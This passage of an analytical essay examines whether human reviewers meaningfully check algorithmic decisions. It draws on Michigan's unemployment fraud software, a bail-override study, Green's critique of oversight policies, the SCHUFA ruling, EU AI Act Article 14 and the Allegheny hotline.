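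The error rate was therefore roughly half as high when staff were involved, but the two groups of cases were not matched. The software sent people questionnaires and could treat silence as a sign of fraud, so the computer-only group probably included more people who had never seen the questions. Cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Some of the improvement may have come from hearing the claimant's side rather than from the official's judgement.

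Even with staff involved, the agency reversed nearly half its findings. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had averaged someone's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. By the interim count, staff had let through about 4,900 findings of this kind. Asking which weeks a claimant worked takes no specialist training, but a person who joins the process after the software has done the calculation may never ask.

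A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record, and employers often didn't. Some of the claimants whose findings were reversed for this reason may have hidden their wages. The 44 per cent figure therefore better measures how often staff accepted evidence that could not support an accusation than how often they accused innocent people.

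The agency stopped using the software to decide fraud cases in August 2015, and trained staff now decide them. If the staff still worked from averaged wages, the change would achieve much less than it appears to.

### Judges who override the score

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial, and recommends whether to release him. The judge makes the decision and, unlike Michigan's staff, clearly has authority to depart from the recommendation.

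Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem by comparing judges in courts that assign defendants almost at random. Any two judges should therefore see similar defendants. If one judge releases more of them, the behaviour of the additional people released gives some idea of how those detained by the stricter judge would have behaved.

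"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications for help with rent, 40 of them wrongly, and an official reverses 20 of the refusals. If he picks them at random, he will on average correct fewer than one of the 40 mistakes and pay about 19 people who don't qualify. A manager who saw only that he had reversed 20 refusals might still conclude that he was exercising independent judgement.

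The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to events such as a shocking recent crime. That looks like judgement, so some people do supply it, but an office that hires a reviewer at random probably won't get someone who does.

Predicting misconduct is arguably only part of a judge's job. A judge might release a man because he looks after his disabled mother, even though he is slightly more likely to miss court. The study would count this as a mistake if he then failed to appear, although it might have been the right decision. But such considerations probably don't explain most of the bad overrides, especially if judges were reacting to recent events.

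### What policies and laws ask for

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises his objection that the policies assume people can do things that, on the evidence, they cannot do reliably. Green also thinks the policies make matters worse, because an agency can use the promise of human review to defend an algorithm it should never have adopted.

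Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate and that its proposed oversight would work. The public could then approve or reject the agency's case. Michigan could hardly have met this test, since even a small trial would have shown that staff were accepting averaged wages.

Green's proposal would hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. A benefits office doesn't have to prove that its officials decide well before they start work, and poorly supervised software may still make fewer mistakes than officials on their own. Green could answer that it is reasonable to check a program first because a faulty one repeats its error across thousands of cases. His evidence shows that a policy cannot assume oversight will succeed, though it doesn't show that oversight must fail.

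Courts and legislators have moved some way towards this view. In the SCHUFA case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency to explain her score. The agency gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice saw that accepting this argument would leave her without protection, since the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender could not. It therefore looked at how much the lender relies on the score rather than who issues the refusal. The ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much, and a lender that overrides one low score in fifty might argue that it still decides for itself.

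Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that they have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as deciding on benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even when the duties apply, being aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it.

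Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that a human's presence alone does not make their involvement meaningful. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, describes the committee's view as being that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee wants stronger rules on automated decisions, but it can only make recommendations. *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

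### When a reviewer adds something

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault, and even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the score.

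These reviewers had information that did not come from the machine. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so a low score could strike them as odd. An official who sees only the score and a summary by the same software is much less likely to notice a mistake. The machine's explanations are a poor substitute for independent information. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A rent official would probably gain more from the original payslips than from the software's explanation of how it read them.

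Reviewers also benefit from thinking about a case before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of prompting this, such as having people decide first or wait for the suggestion to appear. These reduced overreliance on the AI more than explaining its suggestions did, but people liked the most effective designs least. An office that lets its staff choose how to use the software might therefore end up with one of the less effective designs.

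There is less direct evidence on how much time a reviewer needs. The 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors took was plainly too short, but that doesn't show how long a benefits official needs. Time also matters because relevant information can arrive after a decision. This happened in 7.5 per cent of the reversals in Michigan's second review, or about 500 people by the interim count. Some of them might not have been accused if the agency had waited for the information or reviewed the file again when it arrived.

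Most of the evidence that reviewers need authority comes from cases where they lacked it, such as the reported target at naviHealth and the memo that Palmen's managers set aside. The hotline staff show that authority need not be unlimited, since a supervisor could overrule them. The bail judges had more authority than almost any reviewer and mostly used it badly. An office therefore has reason to find out who uses discretion well before granting it freely. It could slip files with known errors into each reviewer's queue, much as airports add images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff check. This would also give Green some of the evidence he wants, if managers didn't turn the results into another target.

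Some researchers hope to train the reviewers' moral judgement as well. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, ran pilots with 13 employees of a company in Milan, 20 participants at a workshop on AI ethics and 15 students. The participants wrote recommendations about an AI tool, then sat in a circle and read them aloud without explaining them while the others took notes. They also had to pick out someone else's recommendation. The employees, who were discussing software their own company was developing, wrote about fear and hope as well as data. All of them agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their work. The workshop participants, who were discussing an imaginary university, tended to use stock phrases, including "human in the loop".

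This suggests that people take such questions more seriously when the system affects them, which would be a reason to train officials on their own files. But the researchers ran the sessions themselves and relied on worksheets, observation and feedback. They did not test whether anyone later caught more mistakes or treated a claimant better.

The evidence for contact with the claimant is stronger. In 15 per cent of the reversals in Michigan's second review, or about 1,000 cases by the interim count, the agency reached the person and learned something it hadn't known. None of those facts were in the file, so even a reviewer with plenty of time and full authority could not have found them there. Contact may also give the official a reason to care what happens, though the Michigan figures can't show that. But a reviewer who meets people may favour those who are likeable or speak well. An official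 can limit this bias by asking everyone the same few questions, starting with which months they were paid for.
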